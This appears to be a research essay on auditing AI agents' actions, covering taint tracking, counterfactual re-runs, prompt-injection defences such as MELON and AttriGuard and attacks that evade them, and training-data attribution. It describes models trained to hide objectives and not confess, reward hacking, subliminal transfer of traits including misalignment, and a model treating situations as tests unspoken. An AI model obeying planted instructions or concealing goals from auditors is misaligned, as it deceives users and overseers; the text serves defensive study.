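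Exchanging all the prompt's states is safer than only blocking the order's attention to the remark. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) points out that when researchers block attention from an answer to a question, the tokens in between have already absorbed some of the question's content and can pass it on. Mixing states still shares the main weakness of the swap test, because the model would never produce such a combination in normal use.

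Once the reasoning is fixed, the model gives the probabilities of A and B directly, so the auditor wouldn't need to sample many orders for each combination. But the experiment would have to cover many saved reasoning texts. It should probably also cover different kinds of source, because *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) separated the direct effect of hints from their effect through the reasoning and found that the relative size of the two effects depended on the hint.

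Researchers could then use the measured effects to test GIF and Sightline, especially on sources that change the action but leave no visible trace in the reasoning or the output. They could also retrain Sightline on these measurements and set its threshold again. Its miss rate would then also cover hidden influence, at least for agents and tasks similar to those in the experiment.

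## Can an audit after the fact show which input caused an action?

A company that questions an order its agent placed last week may have only a log of the run. NeuroTaint, the auditing tool by Cai and colleagues, searches the prompts, written reasoning, tool calls and tool results in such logs for explicit and implicit flows from sources to sinks. A log of one run can't establish what would have happened without a source, so NeuroTaint has to predict this.

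### Rebuilding the path from source to sink

NeuroTaint first builds a *provenance graph*, a map of where each piece of data came from. Each tool call is a node that records the tool, its arguments, the session and any taint labels. Each edge shows how data passed from one call to another, and has a label, a confidence score and the type of evidence for the link.

The graph also covers memory. Many agents save notes and read them days later, but an ordinary label tracker loses its labels when the first session ends. NeuroTaint stores the labels with the note and restores them when the agent retrieves it. If an agent saves a confidential forecast in a note on Monday and uses the note in a report on Thursday, the graph connects the report to the forecast. The restored label shows only a possible path, so NeuroTaint doesn't flag a flow until the finished report meets a further test.

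There are four tests for explicit flow. They compare the arguments of the sink call with every source that has a path to it:

- *Marker*: NeuroTaint appends a unique random code to the source text and checks whether the code turns up in the call.
- *Shared wording*: it finds the longest sequence that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps, and divides its length by that of the shorter text. A ratio of 0.15 is enough.
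- *Similar meaning*: a small language model turns each text into a list of numbers, and NeuroTaint measures how closely the two lists match. This can catch paraphrases and translations.
- *Similar fragments*: it repeats the comparison of meaning on a few sentences of the source at a time, because one planted paragraph barely affects the overall meaning of a long page.

For the marker test, NeuroTaint has to add the code before the agent reads the source, so that test isn't really after the fact. The other three tests measure resemblance, which is weak evidence if the agent would have written something similar anyway. The threshold for shared wording is also low. If the test counts words, a 20-word message meets the threshold with only three words in the same order as in the source.

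If all four tests fail but the graph shows a path, NeuroTaint checks for implicit influence. In one of the paper's examples, an agent normally searches the web and then runs code on the results. A poisoned search result describes a new procedure that requires uploading everything to an outside server first, and the agent does so. NeuroTaint replaces the poisoned result with neutral text, such as a message that the search found nothing relevant. A judge model then decides whether the agent would still have uploaded the data. If not, NeuroTaint reports an implicit flow.

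Cai and colleagues present this as an attack that leaves no trace of the source's content in the sink, but the example also contains an explicit flow, because the server's address came from the poisoned result. The supplier remark is a cleaner case of implicit flow.

### Results on TaintBench

Cai and colleagues built TaintBench, a benchmark of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks, and designed half the scenarios to contain a flow. GPT-4.1 mini acted as the agent, and a scenario counted as flagged if the detector flagged it in at least three of five runs. The baseline, modelled on Fides, mostly treats a path from source to sink as evidence of a flow.

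| Type of scenario | Scenarios | Flagged by NeuroTaint | Flagged by the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow: copied marker or wording | 60 | 60 | 45 |
| Flow: paraphrase over several steps | 42 | 35 | 31 |
| Flow: across sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Flow: implicit influence | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Flow: other | 28 | 27 | 10 |
| No flow: source and output share a topic | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| No flow: output could come from general knowledge | 6 | 1 | 3 |
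| No flow: other | 180 | 1 | 94 |

NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms. Its F1 score, which is high only if a detector finds most flows and raises few false alarms, was 0.928, against 0.522 for the baseline. Part of that gap probably comes from how the baseline was set up. The baseline raised no alarms on four of the frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses, and a tracker that labels every path should not miss so many flows.

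Of NeuroTaint's 13 misses, ten were explicit flows in which repeated paraphrasing or delayed reuse had weakened the resemblance to the source, and three were implicit flows.

The false alarms are more worrying. NeuroTaint flagged every scenario in which the source and the output merely shared a topic, and in ordinary research tasks they nearly always do. If 100 of the 200 scenarios without a flow had been of this type and NeuroTaint had flagged them all, about 65% of its alarms would have been correct, instead of 92%. The paper also mentions a stricter similarity threshold for "safe-control policies", 0.95 instead of 0.60. If these are the policies for the benchmark's harmless scenarios, as the name suggests, the threshold depended partly on the right answer, and the reported number of false alarms is too low.

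With Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, the share of flows NeuroTaint found fell from 93.5% to 54.7%. Cai and colleagues explain that stronger models may ignore planted instructions, so some flows never happen. The labels come from each scenario's design, so these absent flows still count as misses when NeuroTaint correctly reports nothing. The published figure matches 104 of 190 labeled flows. NeuroTaint found 104 of 110 real flows if Opus ignored the planted text in 80 of those scenarios, but missed 86 real flows if Opus never ignored it. The results don't show which case is closer to the truth.

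### Did NeuroTaint re-run the agent?

The paper is inconsistent about whether its counterfactual step re-runs the agent. One worked example describes NeuroTaint querying the agent again without the malicious email. But in the published prompt, a judge model compares two versions of the history and decides whether the agent "would" still make the call. The cost section likewise counts queries to a model on the auditor's side, averaging 457 tokens, and the paper gives no rates from repeated runs. The results therefore seem to rest on the judge model's predictions of what the agent would do.

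A model's predictions of how another model would respond to a changed input can be poor. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), GPT-4.1 read GPT-3.5's explanation of an answer and then predicted how GPT-3.5 would answer an altered question. GPT-4.1 was right 57% to 73% of the time, depending on the type of alteration. Newer models may predict better, but they may also have to predict more complicated agents.

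Even a perfect judge would miss some influence, because it must answer yes or no. Suppose the supplier agent orders from B 95% of the time with the remark about other firms and 55% of the time without it. The best answer to "would it still order from B?" is yes, so NeuroTaint would find no influence, although the remark raised the probability of ordering from B by 40 percentage points.

Another problem is that the altered history replaces the source but keeps any reasoning the agent wrote after reading it, as a swap test does. Taken literally, the prompt therefore covers only influence that bypasses the recorded text. The paper defines implicit influence more broadly, by comparing the original run with one in which neutral content replaces the source.

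*CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) shows that retained reasoning affects how often attacks succeed. Its defence rewrites a suspicious source to remove its instructions, then has the agent choose again. Attacks succeeded 1.75% of the time on average when the defence left the agent's earlier reasoning in place, and 0.29% when it also blanked out that reasoning.

TaintBench's labels follow the scenarios' design, so the 37 of 40 implicit cases show agreement with the designers' intentions. Two of the authors checked the templates and some representative runs, but they did not measure whether each source changed the agent's behaviour. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agent logs, distinguishes between causing an action and justifying it. For example, a false note in an agent's memory can cause an action without justifying it,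 and a document can justify an action it did not cause. Labels like TaintBench's can blur this distinction.

Other log-based tools share this limit. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that answers specific questions about an action. If an agent cancels a reservation, for example, an auditor may want to find the rule that permitted the cancellation or the message that contained the reservation number, which are different sources. The system named the right source 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for the best general-purpose model tested. An answer counted as right if it matched human-checked annotations of the log, which Liu and colleagues state is different from finding causes inside the model.

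### Two pages with the same instruction

Suppose an agent orders from A unless it reads a web page telling it to order from B, and it reads two such pages. Removing either page alone doesn't change the order, as with the duplicated content in Sightline's tests, so testing one page at a time finds no cause. Philosophers call such an outcome *overdetermined*.

NeuroTaint neutralises sources one at a time, so even a perfect judge would find that neither page caused the order. Cai and colleagues do handle the case where two sources jointly cause a decision, and report both, but that case is easy to detect because removing either page changes the order if the agent needs both to be persuaded. Kim and colleagues also remove one source at a time, and they acknowledge that an attacker could in theory spread an instruction across so many sources that no single one stands out. They suggest testing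 groups of sources in future work, though they expect most real attacks to have one decisive passage.

An auditor can also divide the credit among the pages. The *Shapley value* of a page is its average contribution over every order in which the auditor could add the pages. If two pages are redundant, whichever the auditor adds first changes the agent's action and the other adds nothing, so each gets ½. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) tested this method on a simulated failure that required two steps to go wrong together. The method gave those steps 0.44 and 0.45, and an irrelevant third step about zero.

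Shapley values alone can't detect redundancy, although *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes them as a way to do so. Two pages that are each sufficient get ½ each, and so do two pages that work only together. The auditor needs the results for each page on its own to tell these cases apart.

With twelve pages, the auditor can run 25 tests instead of testing all 4,095 sets, by removing every page at once, then removing each page separately, then keeping each page alone. These tests find any page that was necessary or sufficient, but they can't identify every combination. For example, if the agent acts whenever at least two of three agreeing pages are present, no single page is necessary or sufficient. The auditor still learns from removing everything that the pages mattered as a group.

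### Defences that re-run the agent

Some security tools re-run the agent before a tool call goes ahead. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) relies on the fact that an agent under attack follows the planted instruction whatever the user wanted. It runs a second copy of the agent with the same tool results but a neutral request, such as to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it. If the second copy makes a similar tool call to the original, MELON stops the agent. It also compares the original's calls with earlier calls by the second copy, which often acts on the planted instruction sooner because it has no other task.

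With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, this cut the average success rate of attacks from 16% to 0.24%. It required roughly twice as many model calls and reduced the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack from 80% to 68%. MELON raised false alarms on 9 of 97 harmless tasks, but Zhu and colleagues argue that all nine were risky because the user had told the agent to follow instructions from an unchecked outside source. Of the 66 missed attacks they examined across three models, 48 worked through what the agent told the user and needed no tool call.

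*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the user's request and weakens the untrusted text instead. For example, it rewrites "You should send the report" as a statement that the text recommends sending the report. It then checks whether the agent still proposes the same tool call. If the agent proposes the same tool with different arguments, another model judges whether the original call still fits the user's task, so even this method relies partly on prediction.

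He and colleagues also tested MELON and AttriGuard against attackers who knew how the defences worked and had up to 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, the attackers' success rate rose from 0% to 82% against MELON and from 0% to 7% against AttriGuard.

Neither tool would likely flag the supplier remark. MELON's second copy has no order to place, so it makes no matching call. AttriGuard's rewriting preserves facts, so the agent can still read that most similar firms choose B. Both tools detect text that takes control of the agent, but they allow a page to influence a decision the user has asked the agent to make.

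### How many re-runs does an audit need?

Because the agent's choices involve chance, the auditor has to compare rates over many runs. For a test with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of runs needed for each version is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the true rates without and with the source.

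| Orders for B without the remark | Orders for B with the remark | Runs needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 80% | about 20 |
| 40% | 60% | about 95 |
| 40% | 48% | about 600 |
| 40% | 45% | about 1,530 |

Stricter formulas for small samples give up to 28 runs in the first row, so 25 is a sensible plan. The last row needs far more runs because halving the effect roughly quadruples the number required. An auditor testing twelve pages separately for 5-point effects would need 13 versions and nearly 20,000 runs, and more to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%. Unlike self-composition, these runs cover only the replacement texts the auditor tried.

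Even if we know exactly how often the agent orders B with and without the remark, we can give only a range for the chance that the remark caused a particular order for B. If the remark raises the rate of orders for B from 40% to 80%, that chance is between 50% and 75%. If it raises the rate from 40% to 45%, the chance is between 11% and 100%. The lower figure in each range applies if the remark never switches an order from B to A.

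Flagrant attacks are much easier to trace. An agent that pays a stranger after reading a web page would rarely do so without the page. If 20 re-runs without the page include no such payment, the true rate without it is probably below 14%. If the agent makes the payment 80% of the time with the page, there is then at least an 82% chance that the payment under investigation would not have happened without it.

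### Long runs and actions that cannot be repeated

A re-run of a long task often leaves the original path early, for reasons unrelated to the source. If each step has a 5% chance of turning out differently, only 36% of 20-step re-runs will follow the original path to the end. He and colleagues' AttriGuard keeps all the agent's past actions fixed and re-runs only the next decision. This removes unrelated differences in the earlier actions, but it also misses any influence the source had through those actions. Even so, on travel tasks with up to 18 tool calls, AttriGuard blocked enough legitimate calls by a Llama model to reduce task completion by roughly 20%.

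Shah re-runs the agent from a chosen step to find out which decision led to a bad outcome. Restarting from an early step also repeats every later decision, which can make an irrelevant step look responsible. Suppose step 1 is irrelevant, and at step 2 the agent wrongly decides to give a refund in 30% of runs. After a run that ended in a wrong refund, restarting from either step lowers the rate of wrong refunds from 100% to 30%. Restarting from step 3 changes nothing because the agent has already decided. Shah therefore blames the latest step at which a restart still makes a clear difference, here step 2. The auditor would then restart from that step with and without the suspected source.

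*CausalFlow* (2026) uses a riskier rule. It tries several corrections to a step in a failed run, re-runs the later steps after each one, and labels the original step a cause of the failure if any re-run succeeds. If the agent would succeed in 20% of re-runs anyway, five attempts give a 67% chance of wrongly labeling a harmless step.

The auditor can avoid repeating the action under investigation by stopping each re-run after the agent proposes the order and before the software sends it. Earlier actions are harder to handle. If the agent emailed a supplier and read the reply, the auditor can reuse the recorded reply only if the re-run sends much the same email. Shah's demonstrations use imitation tools and do not cover real tools with side effects. CausalFlow uses a model's prediction for browsing tasks that it cannot execute. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) replays the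 agent with the same random draws as the original run and simulates how the environment would have responded, so its answer depends on the simulation's accuracy.

The agent itself may also have changed. A study by He and colleagues found that results varied between runs even with the model's randomness set to zero, which they attribute mainly to providers sending requests to different systems. Shah therefore reports how often a replay reproduces the logged action, and found that replays matched exactly when the model ran locally with a fixed random seed. A company that wants to investigate its agent later should keep the exact model version and the full text of every page and tool result. It should also protect those records from alteration. Wang and colleagues found that few systems report doing this.

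## What if the influence comes from training rather than from an input?

A company can keep every page, tool result and model version, re-run its agent as often as it likes, and still not find out why the agent prefers one supplier. The agent may have learned the preference in training, and re-runs, labels and flow measures can't trace it there because they all need an input. Training stores what a model learns in its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts and that then stay the same in every run.

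Suppose the developer trained the supplier agent on old purchasing records in which B was nearly always the right choice. The agent now orders from B in 90 of 100 runs with the remark about other firms, and in 90 of 100 runs without it. A swap test also finds nothing. Write w for the weights, and let f give the probabilities of the possible orders. Then

f(s, x, w) = f(s′, x, w) for all s, s′ and x,

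so the agent satisfies noninterference for the remark, although an agent with different weights w′ might have ordered from A. The auditor is right that the remark had no effect, but that says nothing about the training.

Treating the weights as a labelled source doesn't help, because every output depends on them and would carry the label, an extreme case of label creep. Measuring the flow in bits doesn't work either. The weights are the same in every run, so the mutual information between them and the order is zero, however strong the bias is.

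An auditor can still expose the preference by swapping the two suppliers' names and leaving the prices and delivery times in place. An agent that chose only on those terms would now order from A as often as it had ordered from B. If this agent still orders from B about 90% of the time, it favours the name. But the auditor has to suspect such a preference to think of the test, and the result doesn't show where the preference came from. The preference might even be justified, for instance if the old records showed that B's parts failed less often.

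### Auditing a model for a hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then tested whether auditors could find the objective without being told what it was. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes the objective as *reward hacking*, which means exploiting flaws in the scoring that developers use to train a model. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. An audit of this kind can therefore succeed, but one model and four teams are too few to estimate how often.

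Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test in which an AI agent replaces the human teams. They trained 56 versions of a Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, is much like a bias towards one supplier. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it, and all received further training not to confess. The investigating agent questioned a model at length and then made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right, which is a generous standard.

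With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0% by using another model to write many openings for the audited model to continue as plain text. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the audited model. Averaged over all the tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the group of models that was easiest to audit and 22.2% for the hardest group, where no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about 2 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which group best resembles future frontier models, and that behaviours which arise more diffusely in training may be harder to find than deliberately implanted ones.

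In one case, such an audit led back to an ordinary input test. Some models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The auditing agent rarely discovered this by chatting with them. When it used a tool that made the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

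### A preference passed on through numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pick up a trait from training data that never mentions it, an effect they called *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the design, which they largely followed in their own replication:

1. A "teacher" model receives an instruction such as "You love cats" and continues sequences of random three-digit numbers.
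2. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. A "student", which starts as a copy of the same original model, trains on the remaining sequences without seeing the instruction.
4. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but only for four animals in an open Qwen model. Nief and colleagues found it for several more animals. In one of their experiments with 10,000 training examples, the share of the Qwen model's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. Other experiments have passed traits on through code and written reasoning instead of numbers, and the traits have included misalignment.

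Taint labels based on the content of training data don't catch subliminal learning. A developer who wants to keep a bias towards B out of an agent might label every training example that mentions B. A list of numbers written by a teacher model that prefers B would get no label, and a person or model reading it would find nothing wrong. The flow is implicit, because the teacher's preference affects which of many acceptable numbers it writes, but none of the preference's content is copied. Any single sequence could have come from an unbiased teacher. The evidence is spread over many sequences, and *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations usually rely on tens of thousands of examples.

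Labels that record where the data came from would still work. If everything the biased teacher writes carries the teacher's label, so do the numbers it generates and the student trained on them. The label would correctly show that the student might have inherited something, but not what.

Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, describes an experiment closer to the supplier case. A student model learned to imitate a teacher that favoured a commercial name, but Madl excluded the name from what the student was trained to predict. The student's probability of producing the name still rose to 0.40 on average, roughly 2,500 times its starting value, because the preference passed through other words that the model represents in a similar way. Madl could remove the preference by editing how the model represents the name in its output layer. The same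 fix didn't work for a learned habit of agreeing with users' false claims. Students picked up that habit at about 63% of the teacher's strength, and none of the four audits Madl tried detected it.

### Why the numbers carry the preference, and how robust the effect is

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, attribute the effect to a *steering vector*, a fixed list of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its internal activity. They computed the average difference between the teacher's internal activity with the animal instruction and with a neutral one. Adding that difference to the original model's activity largely reproduced the effect without any instruction, and the student learned a closely aligned vector from training on the number sequences. When they reset the student's activity along its learned vector to the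 original model's values, more than half of the trait behaviour disappeared.

This account also helps explain why the effect rarely crosses between different models. A vector that represents "wolf" in one model also affects the numbers that model writes. Another model represents wolves differently, so training on those numbers doesn't steer it towards wolves.

Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. It occurred when they trained a small set of additional weights, a common method called LoRA that takes less compute, but disappeared when they trained all the model's weights. Blank and colleagues also found it only with LoRA. It is therefore uncertain how often traits spread this way when companies train all of a large model's weights. The OpenAI results don't resolve this, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

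The effect also depended on the system prompt. The student that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers was trained and tested with the same generic system prompt, which told it that it was Qwen, a helpful assistant. Without that prompt, the rate was 12.9%. An auditor who compared the two rates would find a large effect and might blame the prompt, but the prompt doesn't mention wolves and only activates a preference that came from the training data.

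### Tracing a behaviour back to training examples

Training-data attribution is the nearest equivalent of taint tracking for the weights. It treats each training example as a source and the model's behaviour as the sink. The best-known method, the *influence function*, estimates how the behaviour would change if one example counted slightly more in training:

influence of example z on behaviour φ = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z).

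Here ∇ℓ(z) measures how the model's error on the example changes with the weights, and ∇φ measures how the behaviour changes with them. H measures the curvature of the error on the whole training set, and so how much the other examples limit a change in the weights. For a model with a single weight, suppose ∇ℓ(z) = −0.4, ∇φ = 3 and H = 2. The influence is −3 × ½ × (−0.4) = 0.6, so counting the example 1% more heavily in training would raise the behaviour by about 0.006.

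Like the gradient methods for prompts, this measures the effect of a very small change, but an auditor usually wants to know what would happen without the data. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) checked this by retraining. They fine-tuned a model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, which made it give harmful answers to a much broader set of questions. They then removed a fifth of the examples and trained again.

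| Examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| A random fifth | about 45% |
| The fifth with the highest influence | about 40% |
| The fifth with the lowest influence | almost 55% |

The scores clearly contain information, but removing the examples ranked most influential left most of the behaviour in place. Training on only 5% of the examples produced it at roughly the full rate. The behaviour was thus heavily overdetermined, like an order that either of two web pages would have caused, but with thousands of pages instead of two. The most influential examples also differed between models, so an auditor can't safely reuse one model's scores for another.

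Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tried the same approach on number sequences in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*. The best result was for a preference for dogs in a Qwen model, where the tenth of tokens with the highest influence scores had the same effect as the full data set. Results were worse for elephants, and scores for whole examples hardly worked on one of the three models.

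The strongest method for single tokens looked for places where teachers with different favourite animals would have written different numbers. This applies the two-run comparison of noninterference to the teacher. It requires access to alternative teachers, which an auditor investigating an outside data supplier probably won't have.

Influence scores also require the auditor to specify the behaviour first, so they can help find the source of a known bias towards B but can't reveal an unsuspected one. Their accuracy is also disputed. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the scores corresponded only weakly to the real effects of changing a language model's training data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever attribution method supports the claim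 they want to make.

### Comparing differently trained models

Retraining without the suspect data is the more direct test, and the closest equivalent to a re-run for influence stored in weights. If the supplier agent orders from B 90% of the time, and otherwise identical agents trained without the old purchasing records do so 55% of the time, the records caused the difference. Chance matters too, since training depends on the order of the data and on random starting values. Paulo and colleagues trained 12 models for each filtered data set. Training that many is feasible for small fine-tuning jobs but hardly feasible for a frontier model trained from scratch.

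The test can also miss a real cause if another model learned the bias from the same records and then wrote part of the agent's remaining training data. Removing the records would leave that model's data in place, so the retrained agent might still favour B.

*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that compares weights instead and doesn't require the auditor to know the trait. The researchers have one suspect teacher generate data sets for several different tasks, train a separate copy of the same original model on each, and record how the weights change. Each task teaches different useful skills, but an inherited trait should change the weights in much the same way every time.

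The method finds the trait by dividing the average change in each direction by the variance of that change across the data sets. Suppose the change along the trait averages 1 with a variance of 0.01, the change along a skill averages 3 with a variance of 1, and the two vary independently. The plain average points mostly towards the skill, but after the division the trait scores 100 and the skill scores 3. In tests on animal preferences, exaggerating the direction the method found made the model mention the preferred animal in answers to unrelated questions, and removing that direction suppressed the preference with almost no loss in performance.

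The method always returns some direction, even if there is no trait to find. It could return a harmless formatting habit, for example. Egan and colleagues present it as a way to screen for traits that a person must then interpret. The method also assumes that the trait isn't needed for the tasks. This assumption fails if the agent learned to prefer B because B was the correct answer in its training tasks.

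### Reading the model's internal activity

An auditor can also look for the preference while the model is using it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to describe a target model's internal state in words, and another to reconstruct the numerical state from that description. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must have carried. During Anthropic's checks of Claude Opus 4.6 before release, these descriptions indicated that the model was treating some situations as tests without mentioning this in its output. Investigating agents with this tool also did better than agents without it at auditing a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without access to that model's training data.

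The training rewards accurate reconstruction, which doesn't guarantee that the words are true. Even a correct description such as "prefers supplier B" would show only that the model represents the preference at that moment. To show that the preference affects the order, the auditor would have to change the internal state and see whether the order changes. The auditor still wouldn't know whether the preference came from the purchasing records, another model's output or something else.

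Sheshadri and colleagues found such tools helpful on some models and distracting on others. On models trained on documents and given the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing, tools that read or altered internal activity raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger kind, they lowered it by 3 to 4 points. A tool meant to make models more honest did particularly badly, because the models often confessed to faults they didn't have and the agent wasted effort on them.

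Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted towards safety work that can be useful within about 18 months, including monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives two reasons for this: monitors that read only outputs and written reasoning may catch less as models improve, and investigations of real incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. A monitor of internal activity might catch a bias that the written reasoning omits, but a clean result is weak evidence that no bias exists.

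### Risks that do begin with an input

The limits described here matter less for many of the risks agents face today. In a prompt injection, the attacker usually can't change the weights and has to put text where the agent will read it. That gives the defender a source to label and a place to intervene. The agent's tendency to obey planted text comes from training, and another model might ignore the same text. But a policy that blocks payments prompted by untrusted text works without anyone knowing how training produced that tendency.

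Some trained behaviours also need a trigger, such as a particular phrase or a user's employer. Taint tracking can follow the trigger to the action once someone knows which input to label. Madl expects checks of the finished model to miss many hidden behaviours of this kind, and puts more weight on controlling the sources of training data and teacher models.

A developer can apply taint tracking to training by recording the origin of every data set and keeping that label on the models trained from it. If the records are complete and show that B's sales assistant wrote none of the training data, directly or through another model, the company can rule out that route. If the assistant did write some, the company has a good reason to swap the suppliers' names in a few hundred test orders before it lets the agent spend money.
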